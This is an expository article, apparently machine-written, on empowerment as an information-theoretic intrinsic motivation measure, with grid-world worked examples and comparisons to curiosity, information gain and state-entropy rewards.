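# Empowerment and Related Intrinsic Motivation Objectives in Artificial and Biological Agents

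## Drives without external reward, and the information theory behind them

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later senses. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a program playing a video game, a bacterium or a child. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and a companion paper, *Empowerment*. Engineers have since built artificial agents that maximise empowerment when they have no assigned task, and psychologists have asked whether people seek it when they explore. Empowerment is one of several intrinsic motivation objectives, which are quantities that an agent computes from its own experience or situation and treats as a reward.

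### Learning from an external reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to find the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ.

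Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after ten correct presses in a row. The state is the number of correct presses so far, and the actions are the two buttons. The buttons stick one time in ten, so a correct press in state 3 leads to state 4 with probability 0.9 and leaves the agent in state 3 with probability 0.1. A wrong press that registers sends the agent back to state 0. The agent earns a reward of 1 for opening the lock and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has a discounted value of about 0.35, and one a hundred steps away less than 0.00003. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is ten steps here, and recommends checking whether the reward lies beyond it when an agent fails to explore.

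Learning algorithms make the actions that led to more reward more probable. Until the lock has opened once, every sequence of presses has earned no reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. This is the problem of sparse reward. An agent that presses at random needs an average of 2,046 registered presses (2¹¹ − 2) to open this lock, and about 2.1 million to open one that takes twenty. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the simple remedy of occasionally taking a random action is unlikely to find a path that is both long and specific.

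The same thing happens with language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in software repositories. The training method learns from differences in score between several attempts at the same bug, but for nearly every bug all the attempts scored zero. Stabilising the training run stopped the model from getting worse but taught it no new fixes, and at the end only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Any reward came after about ten commands, with no indication of which ones had mattered.

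Sparsity is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) describes a small decision process in which three of 101 transitions earn a reward. Disabling up to four of the unrewarded transitions raises the rewarded share from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, but a randomly exploring agent then reached the exit less often. The agent's success depended on which unrewarded transitions were available, which a count of rewards doesn't measure.

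A common response is to add a second reward that the agent generates itself. According to *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), this bonus is usually a proxy for how often the agent has visited a state, and it is larger for rarely visited states. The paper also criticizes this practice because the bonus changes as the agent learns, so the agent uses a great deal of experience adjusting to those changes. Other bonuses reward prediction errors or information about how the environment works. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) distinguishes empowerment from all of these because empowerment rewards control.

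### Origins in psychology

The idea that animals act without external reward is much older than reinforcement learning. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace it to Robert Woodworth, who took the word "drive" from mechanics and wrote in 1918 of behaviour connected simply to the "pleasure of being a cause". Clark Hull's later drive theory left little room for such behaviour, because it held that motivated behaviour serves to reduce drives arising from bodily deficits such as hunger.

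Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys kept playing with mechanical puzzles without any reward, which did not fit drive theory. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* (Di Domenico and Ryan, 2017) recounts that monkeys Harlow began to reward for playing then explored the puzzles less of their own accord than monkeys he had never rewarded. Harlow coined the term "intrinsic motivation" to describe what he saw. Some psychologists tried to rescue drive theory by adding drives to explore and to manipulate. Robert White replied that exploring looks nothing like eating or drinking, and that animals often act to increase such a drive, whereas a deficit theory predicts that they should try to reduce it. He proposed instead a general tendency to act on the world and have effects on it, which he called effectance motivation, and he held that the activity itself satisfies it. Harvard University's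 *Robert Winthrop White* dates the proposal to a 1959 paper and contrasts its emphasis on competence with the emphasis on sex and aggression in the psychoanalytic theory then in fashion.

*From helplessness to controllability* describes how evidence about the loss of control came from an accident. Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, Russell Leaf and J. Bruce Overmier, gave dogs 64 trials in which a tone accompanied a shock to the foot. When they later put the dogs in a different apparatus, most never learned to escape a shock by jumping over a small hurdle, which untreated dogs learned to do very easily. Overmier and Martin Seligman named the effect learned helplessness, and Seligman and Steven Maier looked for its cause. On the usual interpretation, which *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* restates, the dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference,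 and they continued to expect this in a situation where they did have control.

Neuroscientists have since reversed part of this account. *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review that describes the work secondhand, states that animals and people expect by default to have no control, and that detecting control activates circuits that suppress the helpless response. If that is right, brains have a mechanism for detecting control. Animals would need such a mechanism to seek empowerment, but having one does not show that they seek control for its own sake.

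The psychologist Oesterreich and Heinz von Foerster came closer to a formula, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites both. Oesterreich argued that people should act so that different actions lead to perceivably different outcomes, which he called "efficiency divergence". Von Foerster's maxim was "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". In artificial intelligence, Jürgen Schmidhuber had meanwhile taken another direction. From 1991 he built agents whose internal reward fell when their environment was boring, either because they could predict it completely or because it was random and taught them nothing. This kind of curiosity gives an agent little to do once there is nothing left to learn. Oesterreich's and von Foerster's principles would still apply to such an agent, because they concern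 what it can do in its current situation.

### What a universal drive should provide

Biologists distinguish the ultimate cause of a behaviour from its proximate cause. The ultimate cause is the behaviour's contribution to inclusive fitness, which combines an organism's own reproductive success with its effect on the reproductive success of its relatives. The proximate cause is the mechanism that produces the behaviour at the time. An animal that touches a fire pulls away because it feels pain, without estimating its chances of death. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes pain as a proxy for survival. Curiosity and a wish for control would also be proximate causes.

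Natural selection favours mechanisms that help on average, so the same mechanism may reliably do harm in some circumstances, or start to do harm when circumstances change, as Salge and colleagues noted in 2014. A drive to explore may therefore have evolved even if exploration is sometimes harmful. However, an argument that a drive would be useful to an animal does not establish that the animal has it.

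Klyubin and colleagues started from the premise that evolution provides little feedback. A single wrong action can kill, and populations are finite and often small, so the researchers doubted that death alone could shape good behaviour in every situation. They conjectured that a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each situation, helps individuals within their lifetimes and so speeds up evolution. Homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature and blood sugar, already does something similar. Its mechanism is general, but the variables are specific to each lineage, so a designer copying it would have to choose new ones for every robot.

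So they asked for a function that was local, meaning that an individual could use it without a very long history of experience or knowledge of the whole world. It also had to apply to any species while adapting to the body and niche of each, which they called being universal. Salge and colleagues later listed a third requirement, that the function should not refer to any particular task. They use the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. People decide this without imagining their future lives with and without the corkscrew.

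The 2005 papers found that several specific goods all give an agent more options. Sugar around a bacterium lets it survive longer and reach more places, high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. In the board game Othello, strategy advanced when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to them, and began to prefer positions with more of it. Klyubin and colleagues summarized this in the rule of thumb "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

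Salge and colleagues use the term "behavioural empowerment hypothesis" for the claim that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. Animals need not compute empowerment for the hypothesis to hold, as long as their behaviour is close to what maximising it would produce. Salge and colleagues said that the work up to 2013 had not settled whether organisms behave this way.

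Klyubin and colleagues still needed a way to count an agent's options. They pointed out that counting the available actions does not work, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several. What counts as a different result also depends on the observer. Someone who sees only a page being turned cannot tell whether the reader used the left hand or the right, but the reader feels which hand moved. Klyubin and colleagues decided to count only differences that the agent itself can perceive. A patient's ability to make a particular neuron fire would not count if the patient never perceived the effect, even indirectly, although a neurosurgeon might notice it. To measure this kind of influence, they used information theory, which Claude Shannon had developed in 1948 to study communication.

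### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all values of x and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has 3, and a foregone conclusion has 0. For an outcome with only two possibilities, it is usual to write H(p) for the entropy when one of them has probability p. A coin that lands tails one time in ten has H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

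Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average after one has observed a second variable Y. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

which is the average number of bits that knowing one variable tells about the other. Let X be an action and Y its result. In the second form H(Y) is then the variety of results, and H(Y|X) is the noise that remains when one knows the action. Influence in this sense needs both variety and reliability. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) also writes mutual information as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the results of each action with the results of all actions pooled together. An action whose results look just like the pool adds nothing.

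A channel is a fixed set of probabilities p(y|x) that link an input to an output. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input can achieve:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all input distributions p(x).

Suppose an agent can set a switch to "on" or "off", and a lamp matches the setting 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. Once the setting is known, the remaining uncertainty about the lamp is H(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits, whichever setting the agent picks. If the agent picks both settings equally often, the lamp is on half the time, and the entropy of its state, H(Y), is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. The capacity is therefore 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits. With the same switch, an agent that picks "on" nine times in ten transmits about 0.21 bits, and one that always picks "on" transmits none.

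Variations on the switch show how capacity handles the problems with counting actions. A second button that does exactly what "on" does adds no capacity. A lamp that responds correctly half the time has a capacity of zero. One that responds correctly only 10% of the time has a capacity of 0.53 bits, the same as one that does so 90% of the time, because an agent can expect the opposite result and capacity doesn't depend on which result anyone wanted. Capacity also depends on how the switch fails. If it failed 10% of the time but the lamp flickered instead of giving the wrong result, an observer would know which presses to disregard, and the capacity would rise to 0.9 bits.

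Klyubin and colleagues also preferred capacity to mutual information because capacity is a causal quantity. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show which variable influences the other. A barometer carries information about tomorrow's weather, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Capacity is defined on the assumption that someone can set the channel's input at will, which makes it a natural candidate for a measure of control. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings.

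Capacity does not fit this use perfectly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that, operationally, capacity describes what coding can achieve over many repeated uses of a channel. With a suitable code, a thousand presses of the unreliable switch could carry a message of nearly 530 bits with few errors, but a single press cannot reliably deliver 0.53 bits of a message. An animal rarely gets to act a thousand times from exactly the same situation, so the figure is better read as an index of the animal's influence than as the amount of information it could send.

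## How empowerment is defined

### The original definition

Klyubin and colleagues let an agent start in a state s, carry out n actions in a row, and then take one reading of its sensor. The actions A₁, …, Aₙ are the input of a channel and the reading Sₙ is the output. The agent's n-step empowerment in s is the capacity of that channel:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ | s), taken over all distributions p(a₁…aₙ).

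The maximum runs over distributions of whole sequences, so "north, then north" counts as a single input. In terms of entropy, the mutual information is

I(A₁…Aₙ; Sₙ | s) = H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A₁…Aₙ, s).

The first term is the diversity of the outcomes, and the second is the unpredictability that remains once one knows the actions.

An agent's actions normally depend on what it senses. To compute empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues remove this dependence and treat the agent as having "free will", meaning that it could carry out any sequence of actions. The back door of a house therefore counts toward a person's empowerment even if they always leave by the front door. Removing the dependence also excludes correlations in which one thing doesn't influence the other, such as the one between a barometer's reading and the weather.

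The simplest example in the 2005 paper is an infinite grid of square cells. At each step the agent moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays where it is, and its sensor reports its position. Movement and sensing involve no randomness, so the unpredictability term is zero. The diversity term is largest when the agent is equally likely to end up in each cell it can reach, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable cells. In n steps the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. For two steps this gives 13: the starting cell, its four neighbours, the four diagonal cells and the four cells two steps away in a straight line. Its two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

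The 25 two-step sequences are not spread evenly over the 13 cells. Five end at the starting cell, for instance, but only one ends two cells to the north. An agent that chose all 25 equally often would transmit only 3.54 bits. To transmit 3.70 bits, it has to choose sequences that end at the same cell as others less often.

In the corner of a large walled room, where a move into a wall leaves the agent in place, the agent can reach only 6 cells in two steps. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. Halfway along a wall, it can reach 9 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

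Noise lowers these values. Suppose the open floor is slippery and, one time in four, the agent's chosen action is replaced by one picked at random from the five. After one step, the agent is in the cell it intended with probability 0.8 and in each of the other four with probability 0.05. It can still reach five cells, so the diversity of outcomes is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, but noise accounts for 1.12 of those bits. Its one-step empowerment therefore falls from 2.32 to 1.20 bits. An agent in a dry corner can reach only three cells in one step, but it reaches them reliably, so its empowerment is higher, at 1.58 bits.

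Randomness that the agent cannot affect does not increase its empowerment. If the agent's sensor also took in a television showing random pictures, the diversity of its readings would rise, but their unpredictability given the agent's actions would rise by the same amount.

Klyubin and colleagues handle death with the same formula. They assume that once a predator has eaten the agent, all actions have the same effect. If the agent will be dead by the horizon whatever it does, its empowerment is zero. If only some action sequences lead to death, all of those count as a single outcome. The agent therefore avoids danger without a separate penalty for dying.

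### The choice of sensors and horizon

Empowerment depends on both what the agent can do and what it can sense. Control theorists treat these separately, as controllability and observability, and measure each as a whole number of dimensions. Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment combines them in one quantity that can take any value from zero upwards.

To show how much the sensor matters, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the infinite grid and calculated five-step empowerment for every starting cell. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells from any starting cell, which gives 5.93 bits. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor reported the box's position as well as the agent's.

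| What the sensor reports | Box that cannot move | Box that the agent can push |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's position only | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lowest near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Positions of agent and box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lowest near the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, highest near the box |

An immovable box blocks some of the agent's paths, so empowerment is lowest in the cells next to it. Sensing the box makes no difference because its position never changes. A pushable box blocks nothing. If the agent can sense it, two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places and so count as different outcomes. Empowerment is then highest next to the box, reaching 7.79 bits, which corresponds to about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. If the agent cannot sense the pushable box, its empowerment is the same everywhere, even though its actions change the world just as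 much.

Because empowerment depends on an agent's sensors and actuators, a designer can direct the agent by choosing which sensors to include. Salge and colleagues suggest computing empowerment from only some of them, such as those for location, if the agent should concentrate on moving around. An agent can also become more empowered by changing its body instead of its situation. In their companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal that lives where there is no light. Its eyes add nothing to its empowerment, and if eyes use resources, selection for empowerment would tend to remove them. If the animal could produce a flash that it can see, the same selection would preserve both the flash and the eyes, even if flashing had no other use.

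The horizon n also affects which states rank highest. From the middle of a closed room of three by three cells, an agent can reach five cells in one step and all nine in two. From the middle of a long corridor one cell wide, it can reach three cells in one step and two more with each additional step. The corridor therefore equals the room at four steps and passes it at five, with eleven cells to nine. Both rankings are valid, because they measure influence over different lengths of time.

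Empowerment is uninformative when the horizon is very short or very long. With a one-step horizon, an agent surrounded by walls just beyond its reach has as much empowerment as one in an open field. With a long enough horizon, empowerment is the same everywhere. Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment in a maze of 100 cells, where one-step values ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and ten-step values from about 4.5 to 6.41. Salge and colleagues note that with 100 steps the agent could get from any cell to any other, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits everywhere and would give it no reason to prefer one cell over another.

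A sensor can be too rich in the same way. If the agent sensed every action it had taken, every sequence of n actions would produce a different reading, and its empowerment would be n log₂ 5 bits in every cell of the maze. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings that know everything and can do everything find no situation better than another. They concluded that empowerment can guide an agent only if its senses and powers are limited, but left open how to choose those limits.

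Empowerment also requires choosing a horizon in physical systems that change continuously, such as a swinging pendulum. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) calls the horizon the essential free parameter of empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) separates how long the agent acts from when the result is observed, which the original definition treats as a single duration. For example, an agent could push a pendulum briefly and observe its position some time later. Models of continuous systems also need some noise, because without it a perfectly precise sensor could distinguish infinitely many outcomes and the capacity could be infinite.

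An empowerment value such as "3.70 bits" means little unless the sensor and the horizon are given. Comparing states makes sense only if the sensor and horizon stay the same, and a claim that an agent prefers empowered states is likewise relative to a particular sensor and horizon.

### Fixed plans and reactive policies

The original definition assumes open-loop control, in which the agent fixes all its actions in advance. In closed-loop control, each action can depend on what the agent has observed so far. These observations can give full control to an agent that would otherwise have none.

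Suppose a light comes on or stays off with equal probability. The agent then presses a left or a right button. A lamp turns on if the light is on and the agent presses left, or if the light is off and the agent presses right. Otherwise the lamp stays off. The agent's final sensor reading shows only whether the lamp is on.

An agent with a fixed plan decides which button to press before the light appears. Whether it plans to press left or right, the lamp turns on half the time. The outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the plan removes none of it, so the open-loop empowerment is zero.

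An agent that watches the light has two useful policies. It can press left when the light is on and right when it is off, which always turns the lamp on, or do the reverse, which always leaves the lamp off. If the channel's input is the agent's choice between these policies, each choice leads with certainty to a different state of the lamp. The closed-loop empowerment is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a lamp with two settings.

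The result depends on what the final sensor shows. If it showed the light as well as the lamp, together they would reveal which button the agent had pressed, so a fixed plan would also have 1 bit of empowerment. An agent with a fixed plan could still decide only whether the lamp matched the light, not whether the lamp ended up on.

Empowerment also depends on when the light appears. If the light had appeared before the starting moment, it would be part of the starting state, and an agent using a fixed plan would have 1 bit of empowerment in either state. An agent that could not see the light would have to average over both possibilities, and would again have zero empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe a range between these cases, in which an agent knows its situation only roughly. They cite a proof by Capdepuy that, averaged over situations, an agent with partial knowledge has at least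 as much empowerment as one with none and at most as much as one that knows the full state.

In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to make empowerment much harder to calculate. Two of them later examined the exceptions with Tiomkin in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025). They argue that a measure based on fixed plans underestimates an agent's control when noise can push it into outcomes it cannot reverse. Someone who follows a fixed plan to cross a narrow bridge in a gusty wind will probably fall off, but someone who corrects after each gust may cross safely. A measure based on fixed plans would still give the second person a low score. A similar problem arises when other agents respond to what the agent does.

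Tiomkin and colleagues define "process empowerment", which measures influence through the choice of whole policies instead of action sequences. In a deterministic world, it gives the same value as the original empowerment measure, because an agent that can predict every observation can plan its reactions in advance.

Feedback creates a difficulty for the mathematics, because an agent that reacts to the world has actions that carry information about the world's past. Suppose someone disconnects both buttons from the lamp, but the agent still presses left whenever the light is on. Its presses then share 1 bit of information with the sequence of things it sees, although they influence nothing. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, dealt with feedback by using directed information, a quantity that the information theorist James Massey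 had proposed in 1990:

I(A → S | s) = Σ I(A₁…Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁…Sₜ₋₁, s), summed over the steps t = 1, …, n.

At each step, directed information counts only what the actions so far add to the information that earlier readings already gave about the new reading. It is zero for the disconnected buttons. The light appears before the press, so the press did not cause it, and the press gives no information about the lamp. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from the version of empowerment based on directed information because it is more general than the original.

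### Endpoints and whole trajectories

Directed information also makes it natural to count the whole sequence of readings instead of only the last one, an option Klyubin and colleagues had allowed for in 2005. On the open grid, the 25 two-step sequences lead to only 13 different cells, but each produces a different path, so the empowerment rises from 3.70 to log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits. From a corner, there are 11 different paths to 6 cells, and the empowerment rises from 2.58 to 3.46 bits.

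*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* combines both changes by taking the maximum of directed information over all policies that can react to the past. This value is never smaller than the open-loop value or the endpoint value, because the policies include fixed plans and the path includes the endpoint. In deterministic worlds, the value is the logarithm of the number of paths the agent can produce and tell apart.

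A larger value is not always more useful. When the measure counts whole paths, two routes to the same cell are different outcomes even if the route makes no difference to anything else. Counting paths can also hide the benefit of reacting. In the lamp example, the light is part of the path, so a fixed plan already has 1 bit and watching the light adds nothing. The endpoint version shows the benefit because it counts only control over the lamp. The choice between endpoints and paths depends on whether what happens along the way matters, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

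### Potential and effective empowerment

All the quantities so far describe the influence an agent could have. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call this potential empowerment and distinguish it from effective empowerment, the influence an agent actually has when it behaves in a particular way. They credit the distinction to Capdepuy and warn that recent work does not always make it.

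Their definitions use skills. A skill is one policy from a set, and the agent selects it by a label z. Each skill can react to what happens, so this is closed-loop control. If the agent picks the label at random, with all labels equally likely, the effective empowerment of the set π in state s is

E_eff(π, s) = I(Z; S₊ | s),

where S₊ is a future state. It measures how well an observer who sees the future state could tell which skill the agent was using. Potential empowerment is the largest value that any set of skills could achieve:

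E_pot(s) = max E_eff(π, s), taken over all sets of skills π.

Suppose an agent on the open grid has only two skills, "go north twice" and "go south twice". An observer who sees where the agent ends up after two steps can tell which skill it used, so its effective empowerment over that horizon is 1 bit. Its potential empowerment is still 3.70 bits, because it could have learned a different skill for each of the 13 cells it can reach. If both skills were "go north twice", its effective empowerment in the same place would be zero. Low effective empowerment can therefore come from a poor situation or a poor set of skills, and the value alone is not enough to tell which. High effective empowerment is more informative because potential empowerment must be at least as high, which is why learned skills can be used to estimate potential empowerment.

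Ji and colleagues show that all labels can be required to be equally likely without loss of generality, even though the definition of capacity lets the agent choose some inputs more often than others. Their labels form a continuous range, so an agent that needs to use one behaviour three times as often as another can assign it three times as much of the range.

They also replace the fixed horizon of n steps with a random one, looking at the state t steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor, as in reinforcement learning. With γ = 0.9, the average delay is nine steps, but it can also be zero or fifty. A fixed horizon ignores everything after step n, whereas this version gives distant states a small and gradually decreasing weight. Someone still has to choose γ, which sets the timescale as n did.

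Observing at a random moment also changes the value of empowerment. Suppose a lamp starts off, and the agent can switch it on at the first step and leave it on. With a horizon of one step, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. With γ = 0.9, one time in ten the observer looks before anything has happened and sees the lamp off whatever the agent does. Empowerment falls to about 0.76 bits, although the agent has the same control over the lamp. Values from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even when the average delay equals the fixed horizon.

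### Measuring empowerment and seeking it

An agent's empowerment in a state is a measurement, so the agent needs a separate rule to choose its actions. Tiomkin and colleagues distinguish the actions an agent carries out from probing actions, which are imagined sequences used only to calculate empowerment. Under the usual rule, which is greedy, the agent calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to next and moves to the one with the highest value.

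On the walled grid, this rule moves an agent out of a corner and away from the walls. The agent leaves the corner at once, even though the probing distribution that gives the corner its 2.58 bits includes staying there one time in six. Once the agent reaches a part of the room where every neighbouring cell also has 3.70 bits, the rule no longer favours any particular move.

Ji and colleagues use a rule that looks further ahead, treating potential empowerment as a reward and seeking the policy that maximises its expected discounted sum, Σ γᵗ E_pot(sₜ), over the states the agent passes through. The two rules can lead to different behaviour. A greedy agent in a small room may never reach a large hall at the end of a narrow corridor, because the first step into the corridor would lower its empowerment. An agent that maximises the sum will go through the corridor if the gain in the hall is large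 enough and γ is close enough to 1.

Maximising effective empowerment leads to different behaviour from maximising potential empowerment. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. The robot has the most options at the top, so a policy that maximises potential empowerment climbs there and stays, keeping those options open without using them. Skills that maximise effective empowerment from the top instead take the robot down the hill by as many distinguishable routes as possible.

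Some researchers have tried to link probing more closely to acting. One common approximation for continuous systems probes with small random variations around doing nothing, which don't indicate what the agent should do. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) instead centres the variations on a planned sequence of actions and adjusts that plan to reach states with higher empowerment. This makes it easier to combine empowerment with an assigned task, since the same plan can serve both.

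An agent can only use its own estimate of its empowerment. Salge and colleagues distinguish this estimate, which depends on the agent's model of the world, from its actual empowerment, which depends on its body and surroundings. An agent that wrongly believes a door is locked will underestimate its empowerment in the room and may leave as a result.

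## Other information-based drives and how they differ

Empowerment rewards an agent for the influence it could have, while most other intrinsic motivation objectives reward learning or variety. Three devices, each with four buttons, illustrate the differences. The agent can distinguish four readings on each device. The first is a screen that shows one of four pictures at random at every step, whichever button the agent presses. The second is a dimmer with four levels and a button for each. The third is a lamp whose brightness never changes. With a horizon of one step, the agent's empowerment is 2 bits at the dimmer and 0 bits at the screen and the lamp.

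An agent that has never tried the buttons expects the same spread of readings from every button, so it estimates its empowerment at 0 bits everywhere and has no reason to try the dimmer first. Drives that reward learning can give it a reason.

### Rewards for learning about the world

Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, divide intrinsic motivation methods into those that acquire knowledge and those that learn skills. The simplest reward for acquiring knowledge is prediction error. One common version is surprisal,

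r = −log₂ p̂(s′ | s, a),

where p̂ is the probability that the agent's model gave to what it then observed. A new agent gives each of the four readings a probability of 1/4, so its surprisal is 2 bits at every device. Once it has learned how the devices work, its surprisal is zero at the dimmer and the lamp. At the screen it is still 2 bits, because no model can predict the next picture better than one time in four.

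Information gain is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. If θ stands for the unknown workings, the reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs about θ after and before an observation:

r = D_KL( p(θ | history, s′) ‖ p(θ | history) ).

The average reward is the mutual information between the observation and θ, given the history. For the three devices, θ consists of the probabilities of the four readings after each button. If the agent initially considers every possible set of probabilities equally plausible, its first press gives it 0.44 bits at any of the devices. After 100 presses of one button on the screen, with the four pictures appearing equally often, the next press gives only 0.02 bits. The reward keeps falling towards zero, although the pictures remain just as unpredictable.

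Learning progress measures how much the model improves. In its classic form, the agent compares how well it predicts an observation after learning from it and before:

r = log₂ p̂_new(s′ | s, a) − log₂ p̂_old(s′ | s, a).

After one press, the same agent raises the probability of the reading it saw from 1/4 to 2/5 and receives a reward of 0.68 bits. After 100 presses of one button on the screen, the reward is about 0.04 bits. Learning progress and information gain are therefore different quantities, but both disappear once there is nothing left to learn.

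### The noisy-television problem

An agent that maximises prediction error will end up in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, and Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, show exactly where it comes from. For an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, they prove that

average surprisal = I(S′; θ | history) + H(S′ | history, θ).

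The first term is information gain. The second is expected noise, the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the environment worked. For the first press, the agent's 2 bits of expected surprisal consist of 0.44 bits of information gain and 1.56 bits of expected noise. After learning, all 2 bits of expected surprisal at the screen are noise.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a larger version of the same problem, a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In half of the cells, every visit produces a new pattern of 200 random black or white pixels. The best prediction is a value halfway between black and white for every pixel, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07 however long the model trains.

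*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the effect by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning, but in long enough runs some agents learned to reach the maze's external reward consistently. According to the study, a poor learning algorithm or a sensor that misses part of the situation can also leave prediction errors that never go away, even if the environment is not random.

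One remedy is to predict only those features of the world that the agent can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this stops working if the agent is given a remote control. Suppose pressing a button switches the screen to one of the other three pictures at random, and doing nothing keeps the present picture. Each press brings log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of surprisal, no matter how many times the agent has pressed the button before. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit, because it controls whether the picture changes but not what it changes to. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore prefer this screen to the lamp, but would prefer the dimmer to both.

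From 1991, Schmidhuber built agents that were rewarded for improvements in their predictor instead of for its errors, as he recounts in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). Random signals earn these agents little reward in the long run because they hardly change the predictor. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a version of this idea and proves that the reward rises and falls with information gain.

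Some forms of curiosity therefore do not get stuck on noise. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, claims more broadly that all information-based rewards can trap an agent and that changing the agent probably cannot solve the problem. He points out that an agent seeking empowerment might spend all its time flipping a switch with many settings. This is a real weakness, but noise does not cause it. An agent that maximises exact information gain would eventually stop flipping the switch, just as it would stop watching the television. Belikov proposes an experiment in which agents have a limited supply of energy and must leave whatever they are doing to recharge, but he has not yet shown that this works.

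However, exact information gain is usually too difficult to compute, and approximations can bring back the noisy-television problem. Elmoznino and colleagues study a reward that compares how well a model predicts later observations with and without the current one. Suppose the screen keeps its picture nine times in ten and otherwise switches to another at random. Seeing the current picture always helps to predict the next one, so this reward stays at about 0.36 bits per step even after the agent has learned everything about the screen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

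Even perfect information gain has a drawback, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls the "curse of curiosity". A complex environment may contain more information than an agent could collect in its lifetime, and most of it may be useless. In a warehouse with a million lamps, each with its own fixed brightness, an agent that sought only information would inspect them all.

### Rewards for varied behaviour

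Some drives depend on what an agent does or could do, and do not disappear when it has finished learning. State entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over different states:

H(S) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s),

where d(s) is the share of its time that it spends in state s. It is 2 bits at the screen and 0 at the lamp. At the dimmer it is 2 bits if the agent uses all four levels equally, and 0 if it never changes the level. If the agent can move freely between the devices, it can reach nine states: four pictures, four levels and one lamp. It maximises state entropy by spending 4/9 of its time at the screen, 4/9 at the dimmer and 1/9 at the lamp, which gives log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. So it values the dimmer no more than the screen, although it controls only the dimmer.

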